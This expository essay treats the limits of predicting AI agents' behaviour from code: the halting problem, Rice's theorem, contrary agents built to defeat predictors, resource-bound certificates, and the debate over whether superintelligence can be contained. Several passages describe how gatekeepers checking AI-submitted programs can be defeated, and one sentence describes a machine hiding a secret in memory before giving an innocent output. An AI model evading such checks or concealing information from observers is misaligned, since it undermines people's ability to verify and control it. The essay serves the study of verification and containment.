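# Certified limits on computation and the prediction of other AI agents

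## Why can no program predict every other program?

In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Designers of AI agents would like one agent to be able to read another's code and work out what it will do, because it could then check the other's promises instead of trusting them. The 1936 result means that no program can do this for all other programs. One way around this limit is to require every agent to provide a proof, which anyone can check, that its computation stays within a stated bound. This might not be enough, especially when two agents are each trying to predict the other.

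### Agents, predictors and certificates

In this setting, an agent is a program that receives an input, which may include another agent's code, and outputs an action. A predictor is a program that reads an agent's code and outputs what the agent will do. A program can read another program, as compilers do, because code is a string of symbols. A program is total if it stops on every input. Many ordinary programs are not total, either by mistake (an endless loop) or on purpose (a web server).

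A yes-or-no question is decidable if some procedure always stops and answers every case correctly. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) also uses a weaker standard, calling a set of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member, though it may run forever on a non-member.

A set is confirmable exactly when its members can have certificates. A certificate is a finite piece of evidence that a simple program, the verifier, can check. The verifier must stop on every candidate certificate, but the search for a valid one may never end. For example, the certificate that a program performs some forbidden operation can be the number of the step at which it does so, which the verifier checks by running the program for that many steps. Any verifier yields a confirming procedure, which tries candidate certificates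 one after another until one passes. Conversely, if a procedure confirms the members of a set, the number of steps it takes to accept a member can serve as that member's certificate.

### The program game

The standard game-theoretic setting for agents that read each other's code is called a "program game" or "open-source game". Moshe Tennenholtz introduced it in 2004. As *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines it, each player submits a program instead of an action. The program takes the opponent's source code as input and returns an action, and the actions together determine the payoffs.

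The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give it these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Play C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Play D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects, so defecting is better either way. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 0, though both would prefer the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

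Programs that read code can do better. Tennenholtz's CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 2 each, and a player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 0. Neither player has a reason to switch, so the pair is a program equilibrium. But CliqueBot only compares texts, without predicting behaviour, so one extra space in the opponent's file makes it defect. To cooperate with every program that would cooperate in return, however that program is written, an agent has to predict a program's behaviour from its text.

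In their formal definition of the game, Duclaux and colleagues require the set of permitted programs to be "mutually halting", meaning that for any two programs in the set, running one on the code of the other must end and produce an action. They can assume this throughout because they work with a finite library of programs and cap the length of proof that any of them searches for. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows an alternative, which is to count a program that never stops as having played some default action, say D. This defines the payoffs, but a referee could not apply it, because the referee would have to know that a program still running will never stop. Either way, the theory assumes that somebody has already separated the programs that stop from those that do not.

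### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Nobody can do that sorting in general. Suppose, for contradiction, that a total program H does it: given the code of a program *p* and an input *x*, H answers "stops" if *p* stops on *x*, and "runs forever" if not. Then anyone who has H can write another program, G, which takes a piece of code *n* as its input:

```
G(n):
    if H(n, n) = "stops":  loop forever
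    otherwise:             stop
```

H is wrong about what G does when G is given its own code as input. If H answers that G stops, G loops forever, and if H answers that G runs forever, G stops. So no such H exists. The proof does not depend on how H works, so it holds whether H runs the program, analyses its text or consults a neural network.

If a program halts, we can confirm this by running it until it stops. Halting is therefore confirmable, even though it is not decidable. Running forever is not even confirmable, because no procedure can confirm it for every program that never stops. If such a procedure existed, we could run it alongside the program and wait until either the program stopped or the procedure accepted. That would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

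In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to nearly everything else a program does. A property of a program is semantic if it depends only on the function the program computes, meaning what it outputs for each input, if anything. For example, "outputs C when it reads CliqueBot's code" is semantic, but "is under a thousand characters long" is not, because two programs of different lengths can behave identically. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does. Rice's theorem is that no non-trivial semantic property is decidable.

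The proof turns any decider for such a property into a decider for halting. Take a non-trivial semantic property S, and consider a program Z that loops forever on every input. Assume that Z lacks S. (If Z has it, run the argument on the opposite property, "not S", which is decidable exactly when S is.) Since S is non-trivial, some program Y has it. Now take any program *p* and input *x* whose halting is in question, and write a new program:

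```
R(n):
    run p on x and discard the result
    run Y on n and output what Y outputs
```

If *p* stops on *x*, then R gets past its first line and computes the same function as Y, so R has S. If *p* runs forever on *x*, then R never outputs anything and computes the same function as Z, so R lacks S. A procedure that could always tell whether R has S could therefore tell whether *p* stops on *x*, which no procedure can do for every *p* and *x*.

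In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Y could be the program that always cooperates. R is then an agent that runs some computation and cooperates once it finishes. Predicting whether R will ever cooperate requires determining whether that computation finishes, and it can be any computation.

### The contrary opponent

A more direct way to defeat a predictor comes up whenever agents try to predict each other. Let P be any predictor for the game. Given the codes of an agent and its opponent, P outputs the action the agent will take. We can build an agent K as follows.

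```
K(opponent):
    forecast = P(K, opponent)
    if forecast = C:  play D
    if forecast = D:  play C
```

K needs a copy of its own code to run P on itself, and it can get one. Programs that reproduce their own source, known as quines, already exist, and Stephen Kleene proved that any program can be rewritten to have access to its own text. Many versions of the program game also give each program its own code. K defects if P forecasts C and cooperates if P forecasts D, so either forecast is wrong. If P never produces a forecast, K never acts, and P has still failed to predict K.

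Banning agents that run forever does not help P. If P always stops, then K does too, since K only runs P and flips the answer. Every predictor that stops on all programs is therefore wrong about some agent that stops on all inputs. A predictor that merely simulates the agent is never wrong, but it may never answer. It is right about every agent that stops, but when given the contrary agent K built on it, the simulator runs K, which runs the simulator on K, and so on without end, because the simulator has no rule for stopping early.

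Building an agent just to contradict P is a gamble. Suppose that P's owner copies the forecast, cooperating when P forecasts C and defecting when P forecasts D. Then a forecast of C gives the contrary agent 3 and the owner −1, while a forecast of D reverses these payoffs. A player who wanted high payoffs could probably find a better use for a copy of P. The argument shows that some agent defeats P, but how often a predictor will meet that agent depends on who writes the agents and what they stand to gain.

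### What the theorem leaves open

The university course notes *Rice's theorem* sum up the theorem by saying that telling what a program does from its source code is "either trivial or impossible". This summary misleads people. A reader on the forum LessWrong drew the natural conclusion in a question titled *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code*. While looking into Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about blackmail by a future AI, the reader had met many arguments in which agent A inspects agent B's code and finds that B has some property. The reader asked how one agent could ever learn from code what kind of decision-maker another agent is if every such property is undecidable. On this reasoning, even two clones couldn't learn this about each other, since neither could reliably analyse its own source.

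The first reply located the error in the reader's argument. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but it does not stop anyone from proving things about a particular program. A program consisting of the line "return 0" obviously halts. CliqueBot just compares two strings and stops, so its action against any opponent is clear from its code. A second reply pointed to the programming languages Idris and Coq, whose type checkers accept a program only after establishing that it halts (in Idris, only with the totality checker switched on), so machine-made proofs of halting are routine for some programmers. A third reply, from someone who co-wrote *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objected that the reader's argument would imply that nobody can establish any property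 of any program. One dissenter dismissed Turing's proof itself as a trick that handicaps the solver by feeding it paradoxes, but G is a few lines of ordinary code wrapped around H, and the paradox arises only if H exists.

The replies are right, and they cover two exceptions. First, somebody may find a proof about a particular program by luck or ingenuity. Second, prediction can be decidable for a restricted class of programs. Any finite set of agents is decidable in principle, because a table of correct answers exists, whether or not anybody has it. Some infinite classes are decidable too. The simplest consists of agents that ignore their input and always play the same action, written in a fixed, recognisable form. A language in which every program stops gives a much richer class, but some programs can't be written in it.

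The replies do not mention that in blackmail and bargaining, an agent's author often wants others to be able to predict it. Others have little reason to believe a promise from an agent they cannot read, so an author who wants the promise believed has a reason to write code that is easy to analyse. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and this author can avoid the ones that are hard to predict. An author who benefits from obscurity will still write code that is hard to analyse, and the predictor must then decide what to do about an agent it cannot read.

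### The argument over containing superintelligence

The same distinction applies to the most prominent use of these theorems in AI safety. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) asks whether a control program could let an AI act when its actions would be harmless and stop it otherwise. The control program would need a subroutine, Harm(R, D), that reports whether a program R with input D will harm humans. The paper constructs a program, HaltHarm, that takes any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and an input, runs the machine on that input, and then carries out a harmful act. HaltHarm does harm exactly when the machine halts. A correct Harm would therefore decide the halting problem, so no correct Harm exists.

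This shows that no procedure can judge all programs. To apply the result to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues also had to assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They accepted that formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs against a specification, works for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", as in train scheduling, but argued that it "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". They said problems like epidemics and climate change need machines written in languages that can express any computation.

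CSER accepted the theorem but disputed the assumption. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, engineers care about a particular program, which they can write to be easier to verify. On universality, CSER argued that even a very capable AI could be designed not to execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people choose which calculations to do and have reasons for their choices. CSER added that none of this makes an AI's behaviour easy to predict in practice, since complex programs have unintended consequences even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

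CSER has the stronger logical argument here. A machine that can run any program need not run the troublesome ones, and the 2021 paper does not show that useful work requires them. But Alfonseca and colleagues have a fair point about scale, since a restricted class of programs can be decidable in principle and still be far beyond anyone's ability to decide in practice. Their example is the "busy beaver", a Turing machine that writes as many symbols before stopping as any machine with the same number of states can. For each fixed number of states, some procedure determines which machines are busy beavers. No single procedure works for every number of states, and the complexity of the procedure needed grows without limit as the number of states increases.

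*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) raises a different objection. Rice's theorem is about functions, while many of the properties people want from AI systems are properties of machines. Fox calls any set of machines a trait, and calls a trait semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. Running time is not semantic, because adding useless loops to a fast program makes it slow without changing its outputs. Fox proves that no non-trivial trait with a built-in limit on time or memory is semantic, and conjectures that intelligence is such a trait, since a version of ChatGPT that took a year over every reply would hardly count as intelligent. According to Fox, containment also depends on how a machine computes, since a machine might write a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it, and erase it before producing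 an innocent output. If intelligence and containment are not semantic, Rice's theorem does not apply to them, and their undecidability is unproved.

The objection is correct, but it leaves less room for prediction than it might appear to. Alfonseca and colleagues derive their result on harm directly from the halting problem, and use Rice's theorem for the separate claim that nobody can decide whether a machine is intelligent. As Fox acknowledges, properties outside Rice's theorem can also be undecidable. Running time is an example. Consider an agent, based on a construction from Pérez-Acle, that takes an input of length *n* and simulates some fixed machine for *n* steps. If the machine halts within those steps, the agent loops forever; otherwise it answers at once. This agent runs in polynomial time (its steps grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*) exactly when the simulated machine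 never halts, so no procedure can separate all polynomial-time programs from the rest by inspecting them. And in a program game, the predictor tries to determine the agent's action, which is clearly a semantic property, the kind Rice's theorem covers.

Fox's distinction is still useful, because a limit on running time is a fact about how a program computes. A programmer can build such a limit into a program and prove that it is there. Others cannot always discover the limit themselves, but they can check the proof.

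### Watching catches violations and clears nobody

Pérez-Acle works out how much a predictor can learn by running an agent and waiting, using the case of a gatekeeper who must decide whether a program submitted by an AI assistant may run. The rule might be that the program must never perform a certain operation, "opening the safe". The gatekeeper may read the code and test it without a time limit, but must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check.

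If a program violates the prohibition, running it will eventually confirm this, and the step at which it opens the safe is the certificate. A thousand steps without a violation do not rule out a later one, and no system of certificates can confirm compliance for every safe program. For any machine and input, one can write a program, much like HaltHarm, that simulates the machine on that input and opens the safe if and only if the simulation halts. That program is safe exactly when the machine runs forever, so a system that certified all safe programs would also confirm, for every machine that never halts, that it never halts, which no system can do.

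Pérez-Acle gives a short example. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote, though nobody had found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. A beginner could understand every line of this program, but no gatekeeper could certify it without settling the conjecture.

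Two other kinds of rule are harder to check, because we can confirm neither that a program follows them nor that it breaks them. One is confidentiality, which requires a program's published output to be the same whichever of two secrets it receives. For example, a program might publish 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but if the secret is 1, run a simulation first and publish 0 only if the simulation halts. The two outputs differ exactly when the simulation never halts, so confirming a leak requires confirming that the simulation runs forever. The other is responsiveness, which requires a program to eventually answer every input. Answering one input doesn't prove that the program will answer the next, and while we wait for an answer, we can't tell whether it is slow or will never come.

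These are worst-case results, and Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical". They also fit the program game closely. If an agent plays C or D, whoever is running it will see the action. Waiting can never confirm the only other outcome, that the agent will not act at all, so the whole difficulty of predicting a single match by simulation comes from runs that do not end.

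### The proposal

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can do its job whenever there is a checkable set of programs that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. It may admit or refuse the programs in between. If the only programs it must admit are those with two instructions, which load a number and return it, then it can decide every case by reading the program's text, and all three rules above hold for every program it admits.

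Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, took this route for AI systems. They accept that no test can establish whether an arbitrary model is aligned, and conclude that alignment should come from the architecture, including a constraint that the model always halts. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finiteness and halting make only one fixed system checkable at a time, and that the guarantee lapses when the system rewrites itself. This is a serious difficulty for an AI that is free to modify itself indefinitely. It is less serious in a program game, where each player faces one fixed text, and an agent that wanted to play again with new code could supply a new proof.

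A guarantee that an agent halts is not enough to make it predictable, as the example of the contrary opponent showed, so the proposal for program games would admit only agents that come with a certificate of a resource bound. This is an upper limit on the steps or memory that the agent uses, either a fixed number or one that depends on the size of its input. A program can loop forever in a fixed amount of memory, so a certificate that limits only memory must also prove that the agent stops. Together, the memory limit and the proof imply a limit on time. A program that returns to an earlier configuration (the contents of its memory and its place in the code) will repeat the same loop forever, so one that stops takes no more steps than it has possible configurations. The gatekeeper only has to check the certificate, and this always takes a finite time. It turns the agent away if the check fails,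 even though the agent may be harmless. Every admitted agent then acts by a time that its opponent can calculate in advance, so a predictor with enough time to run the agent to that limit will see what it does.

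## What does a known time limit change for the predictor?

A predictor can use an agent's certified limit to calculate the longest it may have to wait for the agent's move. Suppose the certificate proves that the agent takes at most 100*n*² steps on an input of *n* characters, and its input in the next match is an opponent's program of 2,000 characters. The limit is then 400 million steps. A computer that executes a billion steps per second can run the agent until it plays C or D in under half a second.

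A limit of T steps therefore makes the agent's action on any one input computable. The predictor can run the agent, which takes as many steps as the agent does, up to T. A predictor that reads the code can often use fewer steps, just as a person can tell from CliqueBot's text how it will treat any opponent. Pérez-Acle proved that no predictor can use far fewer steps on every agent.

### The budget theorem

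The theorem applies to any predictor that receives an agent's code and a limit T, and always forecasts correctly what the agent will do within T steps. Such a predictor must run for about T steps on some agent whose code is only about log T bits long. Here log T is the base-2 logarithm, roughly the number of binary digits in T. It is about 20 when T is a million and 40 when T is a trillion.

The proof uses the contrary agent again, which runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite. In a program game, we can give it a clock. For a predictor P and a limit T, the agent is:

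```
K_T(opponent):
    run P(K_T, opponent, T) for at most T − c steps
    if P has forecast C:  play D
    otherwise:            play C
```

The constant c covers the few steps that K_T needs to start P, read the forecast and act. Assume for now that K_T can run each step of P in one step of its own. As before, either forecast is wrong if P makes it within T − c steps, so a predictor that is always right needs more than T − c steps on K_T, which is about as many as the limit allows. After that, P can correctly forecast C, because K_T has stopped waiting and played C.

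K_T's code is short because it consists of P, the lines above and the number T. Only T changes from one limit to the next, and writing it down takes about log T bits, so one more bit in the agent's code can double the predictor's work.

A program that runs another program usually needs more than one step per simulated step. Pérez-Acle allows for this with a function *g* that converts the predictor's steps into steps of the agent running it. If the predictor takes *t* steps on this agent, and its input (the agent's code and T) is ℓ bits long, then

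c₁ · g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − c₀,

where c₁ depends only on the predictor and c₀ is a constant. On a random-access machine, the standard model of an ordinary computer, *g* can be linear, so *t* must be at least some fixed fraction of T. If *g* grew like a square instead, the predictor would need only about √T steps, but √T still doubles with every two binary digits added to T. In either case, no always-correct predictor runs in time polynomial in the length of the agent's code plus the number of digits in T.

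Pérez-Acle's own version is a program with no clock. It runs a gatekeeper on itself and opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted", and the gatekeeper must determine whether the safe opens in the first T steps. The clock matters for program games because it makes K_T stop within T steps on every input. K_T can therefore be certified, so a rule that admits only certified agents will admit it. Because of the step counting, each simulated step takes a few real ones, which changes only the constants.

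The argument adapts the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The theorem is that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, some problems can be solved in about *n*² steps on inputs of length *n*, but not in about *n* steps. The proof describes a program that takes a piece of code, runs that code on the code's own text for a limited time and outputs the opposite answer. No program that finishes well within the limit can give the same answers on every input, because on its own text it would have to output the opposite of its own answer. Long before Pérez-Acle, *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* similarly argued that every universal predictor is "too slow" for certain tasks, including predicting some of its own actions.

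The time hierarchy theorem is close to tight. Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), notes that a program taking *n* to the power 2.0001 steps can simulate every program that takes *n*² steps. A predictor with slightly more time than the agents it faces can therefore predict all of them. Aaronson also points out that such arguments cannot prevent one agent, Alice, from predicting another, Bob. K_T is built to be hard for P to predict, but it may be easy for other predictors. Anyone who knows that P is always right can work out in a few lines, however large T is, that P will not answer in time and that K_T will therefore play C.

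### Eight gatekeepers and the programs written against them

Pérez-Acle implemented the construction in an experiment called Simulation 1. Eight gatekeepers each had to decide whether a program would open the safe within T steps, for eight values of T, doubling from 8 to 1,024. A generator took each gatekeeper's code and produced a program that ran the gatekeeper on itself, then did the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. These programs were a few hundred characters long at every value of T.

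| Gatekeeper's method | Correct verdicts on the programs written against it |
|---|---|
| Simulate the program for all T steps | 8 of 8 |
| Simulate it for T/2 steps | 0 of 8 |
| Simulate it for √T steps | 0 of 8 |
| Search the code for the forbidden operation | 0 of 8 |
| Judge by the program's length | 0 of 8 |
| Always permit | 0 of 8 |
| Always forbid | 0 of 8 |
| Flip a coin | 0 of 8 |

The full simulation took T + 1 steps. It was also right in all 40 cases of a benchmark that contained no programs written to defeat it.

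The gatekeeper that simulates T/2 steps finds nothing forbidden and gives its verdict after T/2 + 1 steps. The program then opens the safe at step T/2 + 3, which is within the limit. If the gatekeeper instead simulates all T steps, the program is still waiting for a verdict when step T passes. It has not opened the safe by then, so the verdict "permitted" is correct.

The coin-flipping gatekeeper's score of zero looks odd, since guessing should be right about half the time. All the experiments used fixed random seeds, so a program that ran the gatekeeper's code could presumably reproduce the flip. A gatekeeper with a private coin would do better against such a program but would still be wrong half the time.

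The experiment shows that the agents in the proof are easy to build. Anyone with a copy of the predictor can generate one automatically, and in a program game all players have copies of each other's code. The experiment adds no evidence for the theorem itself, which is already proved.

A gatekeeper cannot always save time by checking a program in advance instead of running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle shows that an always-correct check of the code takes, in the worst case, at least a constant fraction of the time needed to run the program there for T steps. A check that always takes less time than that must sometimes err or decline to answer.

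### When the limit is on memory

A certificate may limit memory instead of time. A machine with *m* bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in the program, has 2^m possible configurations. By the earlier argument about repeated configurations, any question about what the machine will eventually do becomes a question about its first 2^m steps.

This makes the question decidable, but the budget theorem applies with T = 2^m, so an always-correct predictor needs a number of steps proportional to 2^m on some agent whose code length is proportional to m. With only 100 bits of memory, 2^m is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* cites physical limits on time and energy to argue that computations of more than 10³⁰ steps are infeasible. Every real computer has finite memory, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, but that fact alone is of almost no use to a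 predictor.

The predictor also needs memory of its own. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs with *m* bits of memory must use more than *m* − *c* bits, where the constant *c* depends on the length of the checker's code. Otherwise, a program within the *m*-bit limit could run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what the checker predicts. An agent with little memory therefore cannot always correctly predict agents with much more.

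To be useful, a certificate should state a time limit short enough for the predictor to run the agent until it stops. An agent that uses a gigabyte of memory and provably stops within a billion steps is easy to predict on a given input, but the time limit implied by its memory alone would be too long to be useful.

### Harder questions about the same agent

Predicting one match means finding the agent's action on one input. A predictor may want to know more, such as whether the agent would ever defect against an opponent of a certain size, or whether someone could persuade it to cooperate. These questions can be much harder to answer, even for an agent that always stops quickly.

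Complexity theorists compare problems by how the work grows with the length of the question, so the notation used for the time limit T matters. A limit of a million steps takes a million strokes to write in unary but only 20 digits in binary. Running the agent takes the same work in both cases, but it counts as fast relative to the length of the unary question and slow relative to that of the binary one.

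| Question about an agent with limit T | T in | Complexity | Problems in this class are solvable … |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it play on this input? | unary | P-complete | in time polynomial in the length of the question |
| Does it play D on some input of *n* bits? | unary | NP-complete | in polynomial time, if someone supplies the right evidence for a "yes" |
| Can one side force it to play C, if that side and an opponent take turns supplying the input? | unary | PSPACE-complete | with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
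| What does it play on this input? | binary | EXPTIME-complete | in time exponential in a polynomial of the question's length |

In the table, *n* is at most T. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation. A quick solution to a complete problem would therefore give a quick solution to all the others. Every problem in P already has a polynomial-time solution, so completeness for P concerns how much parallel processing can help. If running many processors in parallel could greatly speed up the prediction of every agent, it could do the same for every problem in P.

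For a single input with T in unary, the predictor can just run the agent. To prove that the agent plays D on some *n*-bit input, it is enough to give one such input, which a predictor can check with a single run. Finding that input may be hard. For example, an agent's code could contain a large Sudoku puzzle, and the agent could play D exactly when its input is a correct solution. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but to learn whether the agent ever plays D, the predictor must find out whether the puzzle has a solution. If the agent plays C on every *n*-bit input, no known kind of evidence lets a predictor confirm this as quickly in all cases.

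For the question about alternating moves, suppose an agent acts after reading *n* bits from two negotiators, who take turns sending one bit each. One wants the agent to play C, and the other wants it to play D. The first negotiator can force C only with a plan that covers all of the roughly 2^(n/2) possible sequences of replies. Writing out such a plan could take exponentially long, so the plan is not short evidence that the negotiator can force C. But a predictor can examine the lines of play one at a time and reuse memory for each, so the problem needs little memory even if it takes a very long time.

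When T is written in binary, even the question about a single input is complete for exponential time (EXPTIME), as Pérez-Acle notes. Binary is the more realistic choice, since a certificate would state the limit as an ordinary number. The time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems in EXPTIME lie outside P, so this complete problem does too, without any unproved assumption.

The hardness of the NP and PSPACE questions depends on conjectures. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time method would exist for finding an input on which an agent defects. Whether P equals NP was still unsettled in late November 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, and that even a proof of equality might not yield a shortcut fast enough to use. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my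 kitchen*, put his confidence that they differ at 96%, having raised it by a point after Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Even a proof that P equals NP would leave open whether the question about alternating moves is hard, since PSPACE might still be larger.

An agent's author might try to help the predictor by attaching a short proof of what the agent will do on the given input. This works for some agents, but perhaps not for all. If every correct forecast had a short proof that was quick to check, with T written in binary, then every problem in EXPTIME would be in NP. Pérez-Acle lists whether this is so as an open question. An agent may therefore have a short proof that it stops within T steps but no short proof of what it does before then.

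### One run and a trillion runs

If an agent stops within a million steps on every 40-bit input, a computer that executes a billion steps per second can run it on any one of those inputs in at most a thousandth of a second. There are 2⁴⁰ such inputs, or about 1.1 trillion, so trying all of them takes up to about 1.1 billion seconds, or 35 years.

A thousand computers would finish in just under 13 days, so 40 bits is feasible for someone who wants the answer enough. But 40 bits is only five characters of ordinary text. With ten characters, there are 1.1 trillion times as many inputs, and one computer would need about 38 trillion years. An opponent's program is rarely as short as ten characters. The certificate makes a single match easy to predict, but this method is far too slow to answer the question about all opponents of a realistic size.

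A predictor might find a faster method than trying every input, but until recently the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a common reason to doubt that it could gain much in general. The hypothesis implies that the time needed to solve satisfiability, the problem of finding values for variables that make a logical formula true, grows exponentially with the number of variables. A question about an agent's inputs translates into such a formula. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes less than exponential time.

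The refutation does not shorten the 35 years. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a formula must be before the new algorithm becomes faster than exhaustive search. Even the better of its two versions tries every possibility on formulas with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large. The formula for a million-step run on 40 bits is far smaller, so the algorithm would still try every possibility.

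Exhaustive search is still only a fallback, so the 35 years apply only when the agent's code offers no shortcut. If the code reads only the first three bits of its input, a predictor that notices this needs eight runs. If the predictor notices that the code contains no instruction that plays D, it doesn't need to run the agent at all.

### Questions about all inputs

With a fixed input length the search is at least finite. A time limit does not rescue questions about inputs of every length, even for very fast programs. Pérez-Acle gives the following example. For any machine M, started on some fixed input, write a program that does this:

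```
Q_M(input of length n):
    run M for n steps
    if M has halted:  output 1
    otherwise:        output 0
```

Q_M always stops after a number of steps roughly proportional to *n*. A certificate for this limit is easy to write because the program is one loop that repeats at most *n* times. Its action on any given input is equally easy to find. But Q_M outputs 0 on every input exactly when M never halts. If M halts after *s* steps, Q_M outputs 1 on every input of length *s* or more. Therefore, if a procedure could tell whether each program with a certified linear time limit always outputs 0, it would decide the halting problem.

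In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Q_M could be an agent that cooperates with an opponent whose code has *n* characters unless M halts within *n* steps. Anyone can predict what it will do in a particular match, but whether it ever defects is undecidable in general. Whether two certified agents always act alike is also undecidable, since one could be Q_M and the other an agent that always cooperates. As with the program that might open the safe, a search can confirm a defection, but no system of certificates can cover every agent that never defects.

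A certified time limit does not help anyone check a general promise such as "This agent cooperates with everyone who cooperates with it", which covers infinitely many opponents. The agent's author would have to supply a proof of the promise itself. But in a single program game, the players need to know only the two actions that their programs will take against each other, and those are computable.

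A fixed limit, one that does not grow with the length of the input, makes questions about all inputs decidable. An agent that always stops within T steps can read at most T bits of its input, so its behaviour on all inputs can be checked in at most 2^T cases. But such an agent cannot read a long program to the end. If its limit is 1,000 steps and its opponent's code is 2,000 bits long, it must act without reading at least half of that code.

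### Typical agents, and predictors that may say "don't know"

The budget theorem covers predictors that are right about every agent, and it gives the computation needed for the worst one. It does not bound the average, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges. In his tests on random programs, a short run was usually enough to judge safety correctly. People don't write agents at random, but most people also have no reason to put a copy of the predictor inside an agent.

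A predictor can also give probabilities instead of verdicts. *Logical Induction (2016)* describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. For a sequence of programs that a fast algorithm can generate, the procedure's probability that the *n*th program halts tends to 1 as *n* grows if all the programs halt, and to 0 if they all provably run forever.

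The most relevant result concerns sequences of programs that never halt, whether or not anyone can prove it. For any computable function *f*, the probability the procedure assigns to the *n*th program halting within *f*(*n*) steps tends to 0 as *n* grows. A predictor could settle each question by running the program for *f*(*n*) steps, but *f* may grow so fast that this is infeasible, and the procedure reaches the right expectation without doing so. However, its guarantees hold only in the limit and do not specify after how many programs its forecasts become reliable. They show that accurate beliefs about large classes of well-behaved programs are possible, but a player cannot use them to judge how far to trust the forecast for the next match.

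The remaining option is to let the predictor decline to answer, which allows it to be fast and never wrong, but it must then decline for some agents that people can predict. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning (2025)* proves this for the question of whether a program halts within T steps. Here, a system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. For every deterministic system of this kind and every T, there is a program that does not halt within T steps, with a short proof of this whose length does not depend on T. The system must answer "don't know" about that program unless the system itself runs for nearly T steps.

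A variant of the contrary agent shows why. This program runs the system on the program's own code, halts if the answer is "does not halt", and loops forever after any other answer. If the system answers quickly, both definite answers are false, so an accurate system has to say "don't know", and the program then loops. A person who trusts the system can conclude from this argument that the program does not halt within T steps. The system cannot output that conclusion in time, because that answer would make the program halt.

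In a program game, a player can respond to "don't know" by defecting, which removes most of the reward for building K_T. If K_T's predictor abstains, K_T plays C and gets −1 against a defector. If its author instead made it play D whenever it has no forecast, it would get 0. Both are worse than the 2 each player gets from mutual cooperation, so an author who expects to meet a predictor that abstains and then defects does better to write an agent whose move that predictor can predict.

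## How can an agent prove that its computation is bounded?

Someone who writes a predictable agent still has to convince strangers that it stops in time, and a few test runs provide little evidence about untested inputs. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a blog post by a former doctoral student of the computer scientist George Necula, describes how a new maintainer of a popular JavaScript package added a security hole that opened only in narrow circumstances involving bitcoin. Conventional analysis of the code would probably have missed it. A digital signature does not help either, because it only proves who sent the code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) points out that people can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

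Necula and Peter Lee proposed that the sender deliver a formal proof along with the program, a combination they called proof-carrying code. The recipient checks the proof before running the program, so it does not have to trust the sender or the sender's tools. Necula and Lee designed the method for operating-system kernels, which have full access to the machine and can crash it if they run faulty code. Their first policies mainly concerned memory, but a policy can also limit running time if only a step counter is added.

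### From a policy to a proof

The recipient first publishes a safety policy with three parts. The precondition describes what the recipient guarantees when it starts the program, for example that a certain register holds the address of the input. The proof rules are the axioms and inference steps that a proof may use. The verification-condition generator is a procedure that computes a logical formula from a program, called the program's verification condition. If the formula is true, no run that starts with the precondition satisfied can break the policy.

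Necula and Lee define "breaking the policy" using an abstract machine, an idealised processor that checks every memory access and gets stuck at a forbidden one. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. Once a proof shows that all the checks would succeed, a real processor can run the program without them.

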